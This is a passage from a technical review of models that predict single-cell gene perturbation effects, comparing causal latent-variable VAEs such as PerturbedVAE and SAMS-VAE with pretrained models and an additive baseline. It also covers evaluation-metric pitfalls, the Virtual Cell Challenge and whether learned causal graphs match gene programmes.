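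None of the seven models in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison learns a causal graph over latent variables, so their result does not directly test the causal approach. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, provide that comparison. Their own model, PerturbedVAE, divides the code into a background part and a part that responds to perturbations, with a causal graph over the second part. An alignment penalty pulls the background codes of perturbed and unperturbed cells together. All the models below learned from single perturbations and predicted unseen pairs:

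| Method | Approach | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive baseline | Adds measured effects | 0.442 |
| PerturbedVAE | Causal graph and separate background | 0.447 |
| SAMS-VAE | Sparse additive shifts | 0.463 |
| Nearest neighbours | Copies similar cases | 0.489 |
| STATE | Pretrained | 0.498 |
| UCE | Pretrained | 0.563 |
| sVAE+ | Sparse shifts | 0.566 |
| Model of Zhang and colleagues | Causal graph | 0.608 |
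| Geneformer | Pretrained | 0.613 |

These errors include the natural variation between individual cells, which hides much of the difference between methods. Averaging the cells in each condition makes this difference clearer. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was then 0.91 for the additive baseline, 0.69 for PerturbedVAE and 0.46 for GEARS.

Jiang and colleagues reply that averages ignore how cells vary. They report a cell-level R² of 0.98 for PerturbedVAE and a negative R² for the additive baseline. But the baseline also had a slightly lower squared error than PerturbedVAE on individual cells. By the usual formula, a lower squared error on the same data means a higher R², so the R² scores are hard to reconcile with the errors and are weak evidence for PerturbedVAE.

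PerturbedVAE beats the earlier causal models and the pretrained ones. Without the alignment penalty, its error was 0.463, the same as SAMS-VAE's, which has no causal graph. The improvement therefore seems to come from separating the background from the response. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for a version without the graph, which would have tested the graph's contribution directly.

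Jiang and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weak results of pretrained models. A simple classifier identified the perturbation less accurately from the codes of UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer than from the principal components of the raw data. Pretraining rewards a model for describing the whole cell, and most of that description does not depend on the perturbation. They compared causal latent variables with pretrained models but did not combine the two.

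Prior biological knowledge did not give GEARS an advantage on these pairs, probably because the single perturbations in the training data are informative enough. Prior knowledge should help more with genes that nobody has perturbed, since the additive baseline has no measured effects to sum for them.

### Whether the scores reward the wrong predictions

Many replies to these results concern how error is measured. Suppose a perturbation changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. If we repeat the experiment with a small number of cells, sampling noise might add an average squared error of 0.02 per gene, or 20 in total, so the model would score better than the repeated experiment. If we count only the 10 genes that changed, the model's error is still 10, but the repeated experiment's error falls to 0.2.

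*Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common scores fail to detect mode collapse, in which a model predicts the average perturbed cell whatever the perturbation. It proposes giving more weight to the genes that each perturbation changes. It also splits each perturbation's cells in half and uses one half to predict the other, as a reference for what a good model could achieve. With the weighted scores, this reference does better and models that predict close to the average do worse. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that a study by Miller and colleagues supports this argument across 14 datasets and 13 metrics.

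The argument is convincing against baselines that ignore which gene the researchers perturbed. It is less convincing against the additive baseline, whose predictions differ for every pair of genes and correlate well with the measured changes. Better scoring may therefore change the conclusion for unseen single genes but not for pairs.

*AmbiModBench* (2026) blends the average response with a real repeat of the experiment in different proportions, to measure how much each evaluation score changes as the blend gets closer to the truth. Some of these scores don't depend on which gene is which, so they cannot penalise a model for predicting the right changes in the wrong genes. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) points out that studies apply the same metrics to gene sets of very different sizes, and finds little agreement on which kind of model is best. According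 to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, "the jury is still out" on foundation models.

The same difficulty arose in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition in which more than 1,200 teams submitted results. During the contest, *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that participants could multiply their scores by transforming their predictions, for example by increasing the variance. In some cases, transformed random data scored higher than the top models. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that perturbation models do not yet consistently outperform simple baselines.

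Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) requires entrants to predict the effects of lowering gene activity in six cell lines whose perturbed cells are absent from the models' training data. Entrants receive only data from the unperturbed cells and a list of genes. This task comes closer to the original promise of causal models, that a mechanism learned in one setting should carry over to another. Entrants can also no longer rely on adding the effects of single perturbations, because they aren't given those effects for these cells.

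### Do the latent variables match gene programmes?

Some of the evidence that causal latent variables help with interpretation is better than the evidence that they help with prediction. Bereket and Karaletsos used SAMS-VAE's masks to predict which known biological pathway each perturbed gene belongs to. The predictions were right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the masks from sVAE+. Perturbations of the same pathway therefore tend to shift the same latent variables. A pathway could still have a recognisable pattern spread over several variables, so the result doesn't show that any single variable represents a pathway.

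Zhang and colleagues also examined the learned graph. They reduced the number of latent variables until each had at least one perturbation assigned to it, which left seven programmes. The resulting graph had arrows from DUSP9 to MAPK1 and ETS2, and the original experiment supports both. But the model had assigned MAPK1 and ETS2 to the same programme, so these are a single arrow in the graph. The 105-variable model also predicted the combination of DUSP9 and ETS2 badly, although it did well on some other pairs.

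PerturbedVAE's graph has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues highlight an arrow from TGFBR2 to CDKN1A and cite research that supports it. In the model, however, the arrow runs from a programme of 35 genes to one of 27. That gives 945 possible gene pairs, so one pair with a known relationship is weak evidence that the arrow is correct. The larger programme includes genes involved in cell division, sugar metabolism and the development of red blood cells, so it would be hard to give it one name.

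The direction of the arrows is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which z₁ raises z₂ by the same amount, gene A shifts z₁ by 1, and gene B shifts z₂ by 1. Now describe the same cells with w₁ = z₂ and w₂ = z₂ − z₁:

| Perturbation | Change in z₁, z₂ | Change in w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Gene B | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Gene A acts upstream of gene B in the first description and downstream of it in the second, yet both fit the data equally well. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no linear combination of variables can cancel an intervention's downstream effects. Many nonlinear causal models satisfy this assumption, but the linear model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to cell data does not.

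It is also unclear whether retraining the model would produce the same programmes. On real cells, Zhang and colleagues ran the seven-programme model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. In a simulation with five latent variables, the assignment of perturbations to variables depended heavily on the random start, so they set it by hand to measure its effect. With the correct assignment, the learned graph had 2 errors and the discrepancy on unseen pairs was 0.041. Swapping two of the assignments raised these to 6 errors and 0.181. The discrepancy on single perturbations rose only from 0.047 to 0.058, which is within the margin of error, so testing on single perturbations alone can fail to reveal a wrong graph.
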